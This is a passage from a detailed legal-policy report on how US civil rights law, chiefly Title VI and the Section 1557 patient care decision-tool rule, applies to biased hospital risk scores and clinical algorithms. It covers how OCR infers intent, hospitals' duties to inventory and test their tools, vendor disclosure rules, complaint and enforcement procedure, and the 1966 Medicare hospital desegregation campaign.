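A white patient who lost a place might still argue that the hospital changed the label because of race. The closest appeals court decision, *Coalition for TJ v. Fairfax County School Board* (2023), concerned a selective public high school in Virginia that dropped its entrance exam and guaranteed places to students from every middle school. Asian American students' share of places fell from about 73 to 54 percent. The Fourth Circuit upheld the policy because Asian American applicants were still admitted at a higher rate than others and a general wish for more diversity was not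 an intent to harm them. The Supreme Court declined to review the decision. Under the July 2025 guidance, which is stricter, a hospital would probably be discriminating if it picked a criterion for the racial totals it would produce.

A hospital's defense is strongest if it can show that the new label identifies more sick patients, as the illness score does in the hypothetical case, because that reason would justify the change even if every patient were white.

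Some methods use race to train a model but not to score patients. For instance, a developer can penalize the model during training for unequal error rates across racial groups. Patients with the same test results then get the same score, but race helped set the weights. No appeals court appears to have decided whether this is a racial classification, so a hospital that can get a similar result by choosing a better label should do that instead.

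### How OCR inferred intent at Duke

OCR's findings on Duke University's medical school are the fullest recent example of how the office now uses statistics to prove intent. In a letter dated September 8, 2026, HHS concluded that the school had continued to use race, and clues to race, after the 2023 decision, and that this had disadvantaged white and Asian applicants. Duke had acknowledged considering race before 2023, but said it had since hidden applicants' recorded race from the admissions committee and told members to ignore it.

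OCR combined four kinds of evidence:

- **Past practice.** Duke had openly considered race until 2023.
- **Emails and guidelines.** One committee member wrote that Duke should encourage applicants from underrepresented groups to discuss the challenges they had faced. Screeners' guidelines mentioned "Social Justice Advocacy" among applicants' experiences.
- **Numbers.** In the 2024–25 cycle, Duke admitted 3.3 percent of white applicants, 3.4 percent of Asian applicants, 6.7 percent of Hispanic applicants and 10.0 percent of Black applicants. Race remained a significant predictor of the outcome at key stages after OCR accounted for academic and other variables.
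- **Silence.** OCR had asked Duke to explain the differences in grades and test scores between racial groups and received no explanation. It treated this as strengthening the inference.

OCR also considered it important that the pattern hardly changed when Duke hid applicants' race. The average entrance exam score of admitted Black students was at the 88th percentile in the last cycle before the decision, and at the 86th and 87th in the next two. The average for admitted white students stayed at the 97th.

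Some of this evidence is weaker than OCR's letter suggests. The committee member who wanted to hear about applicants' challenges also wrote in the same email that Duke should not flout the law. The Supreme Court had said that universities may consider what applicants write about how race has affected their lives, provided that each applicant is judged as an individual. Differences between the average scores of admitted groups prove little, because they can arise even when a school applies the same cut-off to everyone, if a larger share of one group's applicants score far above it. The applicant-level analysis is better evidence, but the letter does not give the size of the effects or a full list of the variables.

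#### How far this carries over to patient care

OCR could apply its method to a hospital with little change. For example, a hospital might have used an explicit race adjustment until 2022, then replaced it with a score that included ZIP codes and produced almost the same racial pattern. OCR could compare the results before and after the change, read the hospital's emails and ask it for an explanation. A hospital that could not explain its score would struggle to defend itself, and many hospitals that buy scores from vendors could not explain them.

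The method would work badly on the nurse program, however. If OCR compared patients with the same risk score, as it compared applicants with similar qualifications, it would find no gap, because the score itself is biased. If it compared equally ill patients instead, it would still need evidence of why the hospital chose to rank patients by cost. A program that ranks patients automatically leaves no record like an admissions committee's emails about individual decisions.

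OCR's current priorities also matter. On August 28 it announced reviews of five more medical schools, a joint effort with the Justice and Education departments (HHS, 2026). The Justice Department has accused Duke's law school of using essays and first-generation college status as substitutes for race (FOX 13 Seattle, *DOJ*, 2026). These are all admissions cases about preferences for underrepresented groups. OCR has not publicly applied the same reasoning to a risk score that disadvantages Black patients. The legal standard would be the same, but OCR may be less eager to enforce it.

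### What a year of inaction would prove

In the earlier example, a hospital enrolls 500 patients in its nurse program by predicted cost. In October 2025 an analyst sends the chief medical officer a memo describing the enrollment gap among the sickest patients, those with four or more chronic conditions. The analyst adds that the vendor can supply a score that predicts illness, which would close the gap. The hospital does nothing, and in October 2026 a Black patient complains to OCR.

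Going by the earlier comparison of the two scores, about 60 of the sickest Black patients missed out on a nurse because of the delay. An investigator then goes through the *Arlington Heights* factors:

| Kind of evidence | What the investigator finds | What it proves |
|---|---|---|
| Effect | 40 percent of the sickest white patients enrolled, 15 percent of the sickest Black patients | A serious gap, but not the reason for it |
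| History | The hospital used the kidney coefficient until 2022 | Little, since most hospitals did |
| Sequence of events | It renewed the score's license in January 2026, three months after the memo | It kept the score knowing the effect |
| Departures from procedure | Its own policy required a bias review before renewal, and nobody did one | Suspicious, unless it skips reviews of other tools as well |
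| Statements | One email calls the change "not a priority this year" | Indifference, but not a wish to exclude Black patients |

The memo is probably not enough to prove intentional discrimination, because it shows that the hospital knew of the disparity, and *Feeney* requires proof that the hospital intended it. OCR would have a much easier case under the decision-tool rule, which does not require proof of motive.

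A few extra facts could turn it into a case of intent. The most damaging would be evidence that, in the same year, doctors at a mostly white suburban clinic complained that the score was missing their sickest patients and the hospital fixed the problem in six weeks. The hospital would then have to explain why it took one complaint seriously and ignored the other. A false excuse would also hurt the hospital. If it told OCR that the new score was too expensive when the vendor had offered it for free by email, OCR could infer that the hospital was hiding its real reason. An email expressing worry that the new score would "change who we see in the waiting room" would come close to direct proof of intent.

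A nonracial explanation written down at the time could help the hospital just as much. For example, the hospital might have postponed the change, along with every other software change, because it was replacing its whole records system that spring. That would be a poor reason to leave 60 sick people without a nurse for a year, but it would not be a racial reason.

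## Meeting the duty to check patient care decision tools

A hospital that ignores bias in a score may avoid a finding of intentional discrimination, but it can still violate the decision-tool rule, 45 CFR 92.210, by not checking the score. HHS wrote the rule for clinical algorithms in 2024 under Section 1557. The July 2026 repeal left the rule's wording unchanged but made it less clear how much the rule requires when the problem is a racial gap.

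### What the rule covers

A patient care decision support tool is "any automated or non-automated tool, mechanism, method, technology, or combination thereof" that a hospital uses to support clinical decisions. The definition covers paper flowcharts as well as neural networks. Manatt's *HHS Finalizes Antidiscrimination Rules On Patient Care Decision Tools, Including AI*, a law firm's summary, also lists calculators, eligibility tools, the software inside medical devices, and utilization management programs, which are used to judge whether a treatment is necessary.

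The definition excludes administrative tools that have nothing to do with clinical decisions about patients. When HHS issued the rule, its examples included tools for billing, medical coding, fraud detection, patient scheduling, supply management and staffing. The rule therefore probably doesn't cover a model that double-books patients likely to miss appointments. It would cover the same prediction if a clinic used it to decide which patients a nurse should call about their treatment. Title VI and the general Section 1557 rule still ban intentional discrimination through administrative tools.

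The decision-tool rule has three parts:

- **Paragraph (a), the general ban.** A hospital must not discriminate by race, color, national origin, sex, age or disability through its use of these tools.
- **Paragraph (b), the duty to identify.** A hospital has an "ongoing duty to make reasonable efforts" to find its uses of tools with inputs that measure any of those traits, in the wording of the Code of Federal Regulations (2024).
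- **Paragraph (c), the duty to mitigate.** For each tool it identifies, the hospital must make reasonable efforts to reduce the risk of discrimination from using it.

The general ban took effect on July 5, 2024, and hospitals had to comply with the other two parts by May 1, 2025. (Some compliance guides, including McDermott Will & Schulte's *Section 1557 patient care decision support tools, anti-discrimination compliance* (2025), give the May date for the ban as well. The earlier date is OCR's own.)

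According to Manatt, HHS added the duties in (b) and (c) after commenters complained that hospitals often cannot tell whether a tool has discriminatory features. But the duties depend on a tool's inputs, and much of the harm comes from elsewhere. DLA Piper (2024), another law firm, pointed out that the rule does not directly address implicit bias. The score in the 2019 study did not use race, but it did use age and sex, which is enough to bring a score under paragraph (b).

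| Tool | Listed traits among its inputs | Does the duty to identify and mitigate apply? |
|---|---|---|
| Lung or kidney equation with a race adjustment | Race, and usually age and sex | Yes |
| Cost score for the nurse program | Age and sex | Yes, but the hospital may dispute whether it must address a racial gap |
| SOFA tiers for ventilators | None openly, though points for long-standing illness may reflect a disability | Arguable; clearly yes if the plan adds age |
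| Pulse oximeter, a finger clip that estimates blood oxygen | None | Doubtful from the wording, though OCR has treated it as a tool that may need mitigation |
| No-show model used only for double-booking | Often age | Probably not, because it is a scheduling tool |

The general ban applies to every tool in the definition, whatever its inputs.

### What counts as a reasonable effort

OCR explained its approach in a January 10, 2025 letter, *Ensuring Nondiscrimination Through the Use of Artificial Intelligence and Other Emerging Technologies*. Melanie Fontes Rainer, then the director, sent it ten days before the change of administration. OCR does not appear to have withdrawn the letter, but a letter cannot add to the duties in a regulation, and OCR's current leadership may read the rule more narrowly.

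The letter does not prescribe any particular step. OCR would judge each case separately and might consider:

- the hospital's size and resources
- what information was available when it used the tool, and so whether it had notice of a problem
- whether it used the tool as the developer intended, or adapted it
- whether the developer had warned it about possible discrimination, or it had found that the inputs included a protected trait
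- whether it had a process for evaluating its tools

Under these standards, a large hospital with an IT department and a health equity officer has to do more than a small clinic. A hospital that uses a score sold to identify high-cost patients to assign monitored beds has adapted the tool, and would need to have checked that it works for the new purpose.

When judging a hospital's mitigation, OCR would also consider the context in which the hospital used the tool and the hospital's complaint policies. Race as an input would draw more scrutiny than age, because there is more often a clinical reason to use age. For example, a drug-dosing calculator that uses age may need little attention, but a lung function equation that uses race needs a good deal.

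### Whether the rule is still in force

*Tennessee v. Kennedy* did not affect the decision-tool provisions of the 2024 Section 1557 rule. On October 22, 2025, the federal district court for southern Mississippi held that HHS had exceeded its authority by interpreting sex discrimination to include gender identity. The court vacated parts of the rule and of several CMS regulations, but only to the extent that they contained that interpretation.

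HHS's Federal Register notice of June 2, 2026 lists every affected provision. Section 92.210 is not on the list, and HHS confirms in the notice that the rest of the rule remains in force. The day before, HHS announced that OCR would continue to enforce the rule's protections for race, color, national origin, age and disability.

HHS does not appear to have proposed any change to 92.210 by early December 2026. Inside Privacy (2026), a law firm's blog, lists no Section 1557 rule among HHS's plans for the year, but its list covers only privacy and data exchange and could easily have missed one. In October, another HHS office cited the nondiscrimination rule as one reason it could drop its own requirements for AI vendors. This is better evidence, because it would be odd for HHS to rely on a rule it was about to repeal.

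OCR has not publicly announced an enforcement case under section 92.210. Its findings against Duke concerned admissions. People outside OCR therefore do not know the minimum amount of checking it would accept as reasonable.

### What the ban means for race now

Paragraph (a) bans discrimination without defining it. According to Manatt, the paragraph restates the general prohibition, so "discriminate" most naturally means the same here as in the rest of the Section 1557 rule. For race, that probably no longer includes unintended effects, since the rule borrowed its effects test from the Title VI regulations.

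That reading leaves the duty to mitigate intact for any formula that uses race as an input. Such a formula treats patients differently by race, so the risk of discrimination is obvious without an effects test. The reading also has less effect on disability and age, because the rules on those traits still cover some unintended effects.

The duty is hard to apply to a cost score that uses age and sex but not race, and passes over sick Black patients. Paragraph (b) requires the hospital to identify the score because it uses age and sex. Paragraph (c) then requires the hospital to reduce "the risk of discrimination" from using it, and does not limit that risk to age or sex discrimination. A patient could argue that the hospital therefore has to address the racial gap.

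The hospital would answer that an unintended racial gap is no longer discrimination, so there is no risk of discrimination to reduce. This argument is serious, but the best reply is that HHS itself says a statistical disparity can be evidence of intent. If so, an unexplained gap is a warning sign of discrimination, and a duty to reduce risk should include investigating it. Preventive rules normally require precautions before anyone breaks the law. This reply supports a duty to investigate the gap better than a duty to remove it, and no court has ruled on either.

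A hospital could also challenge (b) and (c) themselves by arguing that Section 1557 forbids discrimination and does not mention inventories. But Congress authorized HHS to issue regulations to implement the section, and keeping track of one's own tools is a modest precaution. HHS would find this duty easier to defend than a restored effects test. Patients who sued to enforce the duty would face the obstacles to private suits under Section 1557.

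### What vendors have to disclose

A hospital that bought its tools can seldom identify their inputs without the vendor's help. Since January 2025, a separate set of federal rules has given hospitals some of that help. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of HHS, certifies electronic health record software. Certification is voluntary, but more than 96 percent of hospitals use certified products, according to Mintz's *HHS, ONC HTI-1 Final Rule Introduces New Transparency Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (2024).

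ONC's *Decision support interventions* (2024) requires a company that supplies a predictive tool as part of its certified software to describe the tool under 31 headings, including who paid to develop it, its intended patients and its known risks. This description is often called a model card. The company must disclose whether the tool uses race, ethnicity, language, sex or date of birth, how the company tried to make the output fair, and how fair it was in testing. It must also analyze each tool for risks, including unfairness, and act to reduce them.

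Even at full strength, these rules leave large gaps. They do not require a model card for a score that the hospital licenses from another company, like the one in the nurse program. The software only has to let staff record that information themselves. A company can also mark several headings as unavailable, including fairness in data from outside its own test set and fairness in the hospital's local data, which are the results an assessor would most like to see. No heading is specifically for the label, so a card might describe the output as a risk score from 0 to 100 without making clear that the model predicts cost.

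On December 29, 2025, ONC proposed abolishing the model cards as part of a plan to remove 34 of its 60 certification criteria and revise seven. Reed Smith reports that ONC cited a lack of demonstrated clinical utility and the White House's policy of deregulating AI. The comment period closed on February 27, 2026.

The final rule, released on October 26, removed 14 criteria instead of the 34 ONC had proposed, but ONC kept its plan to drop the model cards. Pennic (2026), in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*, reports that the rule removed the disclosure requirements, the risk-management requirement and the duty to keep both up to date. The $1.55 billion in the title is the estimated saving from the whole rule, so it does not show what the cards cost.

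Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), a commentary on AI in health care, reports ONC's reasoning that clinicians rarely opened the cards while treating patients, that compliance discouraged investment, and that the safety of algorithms is a matter for the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the nondiscrimination rule. A large majority of commenters opposed the change, and some replied that the cards were mainly useful to the staff who buy and oversee software.

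The commenters had the better argument, because a hospital's purchasing committee has time to read how a sepsis alert was trained, even if a doctor on a night shift does not. ONC's reliance on the nondiscrimination rule is awkward too, because that rule makes hospitals responsible for checking their tools, and the cards were one of the easiest ways to do it. Many of these tools also fall outside FDA review.

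The disclosure requirements remain in force until December 28, 2026. Before then, a hospital should save a copy of the card for every predictive tool in its record system, because vendors may stop maintaining the cards. After that date, the hospital will have to get the same information by contract.

### A procedure for hospitals

Many hospitals already do some of this work. In the American Hospital Association's 2024 survey, 74 percent of hospitals with predictive AI had evaluated at least some of it for bias. In the 2023 survey, 44 percent of hospitals with predictive models had tested them for bias on their own patients' data, compared with 61 percent that had tested them for accuracy. The 2023 question covered only local data, which may explain much of the difference between the years. Both surveys came before the May 2025 deadline.

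#### Inventory

The rule requires hospitals to identify "uses" of tools, so each use should have its own entry on the hospital's list. A cost score used to select patients for both a nurse program and monitored beds should be listed twice, because the two uses can harm different patients in different ways.

A hospital can list every clinical tool it uses or only those it knows use a protected trait. The full list takes more work, but a tool's inputs aren't known until someone checks them. The shorter list would not save much work anyway, because so many clinical scores include age.

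The most common mistake is likely to be relying on the IT department for a list of the hospital's AI. That list would include the new sepsis model but leave out the breathing-test machine whose default settings adjust for race, the triage flowchart in the emergency plan, and the calculators that doctors use on their phones. The hospital should ask each department how it decides which patients get which care. Because the duty is ongoing, the hospital also needs a way to add new tools to its inventory, and the simplest is to require an entry before every purchase and major update.

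#### Vendor questions

ONC's 31 headings make a good questionnaire, and Nonalgorithmic advises hospitals to write them into purchase contracts and require fresh answers with each update. A short list would include:

- What exact quantity did you train the model to predict?
- Which protected traits does it use, directly or through something calculated from them?
- Which patients did you train it on, and which did you exclude?
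- How did it perform for each racial group, judged against what outcome, and in whose data?
- What will change in an update, and will you tell us before you install it?

ONC left out the first question. "We don't use race" does not adequately answer the second, because age, sex and disability also trigger the duty.

If the vendor will not answer, OCR's letter suggests a test. Staff enter a made-up patient in a copy of the system that does not affect real care, change only the recorded sex or race, and see whether the score is different. This can show that the tool uses sex or race directly, but it will not detect a ZIP code that stands in for race or a badly chosen label. The hospital then has to decide whether to buy a different tool. Under OCR's factors, a hospital that asked the vendor, got no answer and ran its own tests is in a much better position than one that never asked.

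#### Triage by risk

A hospital with 200 tools on its list cannot examine them all at once, and the reasonable efforts standard does not require it to. It should start with tools that use race, then review those used to allocate scarce resources, especially where staff seldom override the result. It should review a tool sooner if medical journals have reported its flaws, because the hospital will struggle to claim that it had no notice.

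On that basis, a race-adjusted lung equation comes first. The nurse program's cost score is second because it determines who gets a nurse and few patients know it exists. A score that uses age to predict falls can wait if it only determines who gets nonslip socks. Hospitals that rank their tools by technical novelty tend to spend months on a chatbot while an old equation still affects patients' diagnoses.

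#### Testing

The rule does not expressly require statistical testing, and OCR's letter mentions audits only as one possible measure. But a large hospital probably could not know a care-rationing tool's risk of discrimination without such testing. The test should compare patients with equal need, using the methods for measuring a racial gap, and should cover groups whose traits are not among the tool's inputs. A score that uses only age and sex can still fail for Black patients or for people who speak little English.

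To check a score, a hospital usually chooses between the vendor's national results and its own records. National results cover more patients but can miss a problem caused by local conditions, such as the closing of a neighborhood clinic. A small hospital may have too few patients to learn much from its own records, and could pool its data with other hospitals that use the same score.

A single test before launch is not enough, because patients, prices and software change. From December 28, ONC will no longer require developers to monitor their tools for this, so a hospital that relies on the vendor may find that nobody is monitoring the tool. Repeating the test every year and after each major update would be a sensible minimum for the riskiest tools.

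A hospital that avoids testing is likely to break the duty to check, though some lawyers may advise against testing because a bad result could later help to prove intent. It is safer to decide before the test who will receive the result, who can order a change and how soon they have to respond.

#### Mitigation

Replacing the tool, or changing its label or threshold for everyone, is usually the strongest remedy because staff don't have to remember anything. In its letter, OCR gives the example of replacing the race-adjusted kidney equation with one that does not use race. OCR also allows a hospital to keep the old equation if staff follow protocols that prevent discrimination, but that made little sense even in 2025, when a better equation was available for free.

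Some tools have no ready replacement. Pulse oximeters can overestimate blood oxygen in patients with darker skin, so a patient who needs to be admitted may look well enough to go home. The letter suggests training staff to consider other signs of respiratory distress and auditing whether they do. A hospital should apply these extra checks to every patient with a borderline reading, which will catch patients the device misreads without basing treatment on their recorded race.

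Hospitals turn most readily to human review, which the letter recommends, but it is often a weak remedy. Doctors in the 2019 study could override the score but hardly corrected its bias. Review works better when it targets a known flaw, as when a doctor looks at every patient with a short billing history. A warning in a training manual does less. Setting separate cut-offs by race would be intentional discrimination. The hospital should also reconsider patients the tool has already passed over, since fixing the score later doesn't help them.

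#### Records

OCR judges a hospital's efforts, so the hospital needs to be able to show what it did. The file for each tool should contain the vendor's answers (or its refusal to give any), dated test results, and the hospital's decision and its reasons. If the hospital kept a flawed tool because the alternative was worse, the file should explain the comparison.

Staff overrides belong in the records too. In Medicare's WISeR pilot, companies use AI to help decide whether to approve certain treatments in advance. Nonalgorithmic reports that in Texas the AI approved 62 percent of requests and clinicians' review raised that to 84 percent, citing documents that the Electronic Frontier Foundation obtained through a lawsuit. The public learned only from those documents that reviewers had approved more than half of the requests the AI had not. A hospital that logs each override with a reason can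 likewise learn how often its staff disagree with its own scores, and why.

If the hospital ignored its analyst's memo, its file would show that it renewed the license without the bias review its own policy required. The file would also contain the vendor's offer of a better score. The hospital could still argue that the duty to mitigate does not cover an unintended racial gap, but it would have trouble pointing to any effort in the file.

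## Filing, investigating and resolving a case

The Black patient in the earlier example complains to OCR in October 2026, a year after the analyst's memo about the nurse program. She can also sue the hospital, whether or not she complains. OCR can demand the hospital's data, which she cannot easily do herself, but it is slow and has other priorities. A court can award her money, but only for intentional discrimination and only for some kinds of loss.

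The HHS Title VI regulation sets out the steps of an OCR case, which the table lists as they appeared in eCFR on June 10, 2026. HHS's July rule addressed discriminatory effects and appears not to have changed the procedure. In August the Section 1557 regulation still used these steps, according to eCFR's *Procedures for health programs and activities conducted by recipients and State Exchanges*, so one complaint can rely on both laws.

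| Step | Rule | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Complaint | 45 CFR 80.7(b) | A written complaint within 180 days, unless OCR extends the time |
| Compliance review | 80.7(a) | Nothing from the public; OCR reviews recipients "from time to time" |
| Access to records | 80.6(c) | The hospital opens its records and premises during business hours |
| Informal resolution | 80.7(d) | OCR settles the matter informally "whenever possible" |
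| Ending federal funds | 80.8(c), 80.9, 80.10 | A hearing, a finding on the record, a report to Congress and a 30-day wait |
| Referral to the Justice Department | 80.8(a) and (d) | Notice to the hospital and a wait of at least 10 days |
| Court review | 80.11 | The hospital can challenge the decision in federal court |

### Filing the complaint

Anyone who believes that they, or a specific class of people, have suffered discrimination can file a complaint, personally or through a representative. The person filing does not have to be a patient, so the analyst who wrote the memo about the nurse program could file. In August 2024 the Wisconsin Institute for Law & Liberty, a conservative law firm, filed a complaint on behalf of Do No Harm, a group that opposes racial preferences in medicine. The complaint alleged that the Cleveland Clinic treated white people differently in its Minority Stroke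 Program and Minority Men's Health Center, according to HHS's acknowledgment letter (2024). The hospital may not retaliate against anyone who complains or helps an investigation, and OCR must keep a complainant's identity confidential except where its work requires disclosure.

The 180 days run from the date of the alleged discrimination. If the hospital passed the patient over on March 2, 2026, the deadline was August 29 and her October complaint is late. She can ask OCR for an extension on the ground that nobody told her the hospital had used a score to make the decision. If the hospital rescored its patients in September and left her out again, she can also file a complaint about that decision and describe the March one as background.

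OCR's form takes about 45 minutes, by its own estimate in the Federal Register (2026), and collects only the minimum that OCR needs for initial processing. A complaint about an algorithm therefore needs an attachment, which should cover:

- **The decision.** What the patient did not get, when, and who told her.
- **The tool.** Its name if she knows it. Otherwise, any sign that software made the choice, such as a letter that mentions a "risk level."
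- **The comparison.** Evidence that equally ill patients of another race fared better, such as a published study of the same product.
- **Knowledge and motive.** Who at the hospital knew of the problem, and when.
- **The laws.** Title VI for intentional discrimination and the decision-tool rule for a failure to check, with the disability, age or Hill-Burton rules if they fit.
- **The records.** Which files OCR should ask for, starting with the label and the hospital's own bias tests.

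The last two items have mattered most since July. OCR can easily justify closing a complaint that alleges only a racial gap. If the patient also alleges that the hospital never checked a tool that uses age and sex, OCR can investigate that claim without having to find a motive.

### OCR's caseload and priorities

OCR expects about 47,500 complaints a year, roughly 32,000 about medical privacy and 15,500 about civil rights or conscience (the right of health workers and institutions to refuse to take part in care such as abortion). According to HHS's *FY 2027 Budget in Brief*, the office had 111 investigators in fiscal year 2010 and 60 in fiscal year 2022. That year it received a record 51,788 complaints, or about 860 per investigator.

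The backlog rose from 6,532 cases at the end of fiscal year 2024 to 21,936 a year later. HHS blames more than a decade of tight budgets for the backlog and for its many vacant investigator posts. In its budget document, HHS calls this a civil rights backlog but does not break it down by type of case or give a count of investigators after 2022.

A complaint can wait months before OCR opens an investigation. On October 16, 2025, OCR received a complaint from the Equal Protection Project, a conservative legal group, alleging discrimination at the federal agency for mental health and addiction services. More than seven months later, in a letter of May 28, 2026, HHS (2026) told the group that it was opening an investigation. The complaint was against a part of HHS itself, so a hospital case might move at a different speed.

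HHS reorganized OCR while this backlog was growing. It announced the change on May 18, 2026, effective June 28, according to the Rural Health Information Hub's *Statement of Organization, Functions, and Delegations of Authority* (2026). The reorganization gave OCR separate divisions for civil rights, for conscience and religious freedom, and for health privacy. The Biden administration had merged the first two into a policy division in 2023, and HHS has now abolished that division and moved its staff. Bloomberg Government's *RFK Jr. to Reorganize Civil Rights Office With Religion Focus* (2026) reports that HHS planned to hire investigators, policy staff and a senior executive for the conscience division. HHS said it expected no staff cuts.

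Critics doubt that conscience cases need the extra attention. The Center for Reproductive Rights and National Women's Law Center's *Request Under the Freedom of Information Act* (2026) notes that HHS described such complaints in August as a "smaller portion" of the total, and that they made up 7 percent of complaints in 2022. The two groups oppose the administration's conscience policy in general, but the figures are HHS's own. The groups fear that the change will take investigators away from discrimination cases. That depends on where the new investigators come from, which HHS has not made clear.

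OCR's race cases in 2025 and 2026 have mostly concerned universities. In May 2025, OCR and the Education Department found that Columbia University had violated Title VI through deliberate indifference to the harassment of Jewish students. That month OCR also warned medical schools against using race, or neutral stand-ins for race, in admissions. The reviews of five more medical schools and the findings against Duke followed in 2026. Medina and Azim (2026), in *HHS Enforcement Restructuring Signals Compliance Risks*, also count nearly 20 conscience-related enforcement actions. Of the ten news releases that HHS listed for OCR between mid-March and the end of July 2026, three are about ransomware and none is about a hospital algorithm.

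One race case does concern patients, a complaint against the Cleveland Clinic that OCR closed days before President Trump took office in January 2025. The new administration granted a request to reconsider and reopened it, according to *Trump Administration Re-Opens Investigation into Cleveland Clinic's Racially Discriminatory Patient Programming*, from the complainant's lawyers at the Wisconsin Institute for Law & Liberty. A patient whose complaint OCR closes this year could likewise ask a later administration to reconsider.

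### Investigation and findings

The regulation requires OCR to investigate promptly, even without a complaint, whenever a review, a report or "any other information" suggests a possible violation, so a journal article about a biased score would be enough. Compliance reviews suit algorithms better than individual complaints do, because a review can cover everyone the hospital scored, while a single patient's file rarely shows anything wrong. The 180-day limit on complaints also does not apply to reviews.

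For the nurse program, OCR would want a table of all 10,000 patients with their race, chronic conditions, scores, offers and enrollment. It would also want the vendor's description of the label, the history of changes to the score, the log of staff overrides, and the emails about the analyst's memo. The June text of the regulation lists patients' racial and ethnic data as an example of what recipients should have available. Federal privacy rules let a hospital give patient records to an agency that oversees health care, so patient privacy is no reason to refuse.

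A hospital also cannot withhold information because it contains the vendor's trade secrets. HHS may not disclose confidential information that it obtains this way, except where necessary in formal enforcement proceedings or where other law requires it. The hospital should mark the vendor's documents as confidential before handing them over. If only the vendor has the formula and refuses to share it, OCR has to work from the scores. These are often sufficient, because OCR can compare the scores of patients from different groups who have equal need.

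Refusing access is itself a violation, so a hospital that refuses risks more than one that hands over embarrassing data. The Baylor case began with a refusal.

If OCR finds that no action is warranted, it must tell the hospital and the complainant in writing. If it finds a violation, it informs the hospital and tries to settle. It can also send preliminary findings and negotiate before it reaches a conclusion. The regulation gives the complainant no hearing on a dismissal and no veto over a settlement, and it gives OCR no power to award her damages.

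### Resolution agreements

Most cases that OCR pursues end in a voluntary resolution agreement, a contract in which the hospital promises changes and OCR agrees to close the case. Medina and Azim report that Melanie Fontes Rainer, who directed OCR until January 2025, described voluntary compliance as the office's "primary objective."

The largest recent hospital agreement on race involved Cedars-Sinai Medical Center in Los Angeles. Kira Johnson, a Black woman, died there in 2016 after a cesarean delivery. Her husband, Charles Johnson IV, complained, and OCR opened a compliance review of maternity care in June 2022. According to the Los Angeles Times (2024), OCR reported signs in its preliminary letter that the hospital had departed from its own hemorrhage care standards. Cedars-Sinai stressed that the letter contained no final conclusions, and HHS agreed.

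After 31 months, OCR and Cedars-Sinai signed an agreement on January 16, 2025, four days before the change of administration. HHS's *Voluntary Resolution Agreement* resolved the review under both Title VI and Section 1557. OCR did not determine that the hospital had broken the law, according to the North Carolina Medical Society. The hospital's obligations included staff training (National Partnership for Women & Families, *Trump Administration's Executive Order Threatens a Historic Settlement*) and early-warning measures in maternity care (Alpert Reyes, 2025, *Cedars-Sinai, federal agency reach agreement on maternal care for patients of color*). The National Partnership fears that the executive order against disparate-impact liability will undo the agreement. The order does tell agencies to reconsider matters that rest on that theory, which leaves an agreement without a finding of intent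 vulnerable.

OCR can also settle a case before fully investigating it. It did so with the University of Pittsburgh Medical Center, according to HHS's *Summary of Selected OCR Compliance Reviews and Complaint Investigations*. The medical center had closed its hospital in Braddock, a largely Black town, in 2010, and it agreed to provide door-to-door transport to its other facilities. This remedy resembles the shuttle bus in the Wilmington case, and OCR would now find it hard to obtain without evidence of intent.

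OCR does not appear to have announced the resolution of any race case about a hospital algorithm, so hospitals and their lawyers have no published agreement to copy. The closest examples are its pandemic agreements on triage scores, which concerned disability and age. OCR closes many cases without a news release, so an unannounced settlement is possible. A sensible agreement for the nurse program would require a new label with one cut-off for everybody, annual tests comparing patients with equal need, a review of the patients the old score missed, and reports to OCR for two or three years.

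### Ending federal funds

If the hospital will not agree, HHS can start proceedings to end its federal funding. HHS must first tell the hospital how it has failed to comply and determine that it cannot get the hospital to comply voluntarily. The hospital then has at least 20 days to ask for a hearing, where it can bring a lawyer, introduce evidence and cross-examine witnesses. The decision must rule on each finding and identify every requirement the hospital broke. The Secretary of HHS then sends a full written report to the House and Senate committees responsible for the program, and the order ending funding cannot take effect until 30 days later. A hospital that loses can go to court, and it can regain its funding at any time by showing that it has corrected the problem.

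The order must also be limited to the particular program, or part of one, in which HHS found the violation, a limit lawyers call the pinpoint provision. The 1987 law broadened Title VI's coverage to whole institutions but did not repeal this limit. In *Board of Public Instruction of Taylor County v. Finch* (1969), the Fifth Circuit held that the government could not cut off all of a Florida school district's grants merely because its schools were segregated. HHS's predecessor had to find, for each funded program, either that it discriminated or that discrimination elsewhere had made it discriminatory too.

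Under this limit, the hypothetical hospital's grant for 200 places in the nurse program is clearly at risk if managers discriminated in filling them. The $80 million from Medicare Part A pays for inpatient stays, so OCR would need to show that discrimination in the nurse program affected those stays too. OCR could reach the Medicare money much more easily if the hospital used the same score, with the same motive, to assign the monitored beds in its 1967 wing.

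### Referral to the Justice Department

HHS can instead refer the hospital to the Justice Department, which can sue to enforce the hospital's assurance of compliance or other federal rights. HHS must notify the hospital and wait at least 10 days, while continuing to try to persuade it to comply, but does not have to report to Congress. A judge can order the hospital to change its score without reducing funds for patient care, so referral is the more practical sanction for a flaw in one algorithm.

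The Justice Department's capacity has shrunk. Congress funded 626 positions in its Civil Rights Division for 2025 and 353 for 2026, and the department has asked for 639 for 2027, according to its budget figures. The request includes 11 positions to pursue illegal diversity programs in education and employment. A referral about a risk score would compete with that work for staff.

### The 1966 hospital campaign

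The government has only once threatened to withhold money from hospitals on a large scale, and the threat worked quickly. Medicare was due to start paying on July 1, 1966. Many Southern hospitals still turned Black patients away or kept them in separate wards, and many Northern ones assigned rooms by race. The Johnson administration decided that no hospital would receive Medicare money until it had shown that it complied with Title VI. In March, Surgeon General William Stewart wrote to the country's hospitals explaining the requirements.

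A new Office of Equal Health Opportunity in the Public Health Service ran the inspections with a few hundred people, most of them on loan from other federal offices. Each hospital signed an assurance and answered questions about its patients, room assignments, staff doctors and training programs. Inspectors then visited hospitals whose answers looked doubtful. They walked through the wards to see who shared rooms, checked waiting areas and cafeterias, and asked whether Black doctors could admit patients. If the racial mix of patients differed markedly from that of the surrounding area, the office expected the hospital to find out why. *The Power to Heal* (2016), David Barton Smith's history of the campaign, describes how Black hospital workers and local civil rights groups passed information to the inspectors, which made it harder for a hospital to hide that it had rearranged its wards for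 a visit.

About 1,000 hospitals integrated in under four months. When Medicare began, more than 90 percent of the nearly 7,000 eligible hospitals had satisfied the inspectors. Most of the holdouts, which were largely in the Deep South, complied over the following year.

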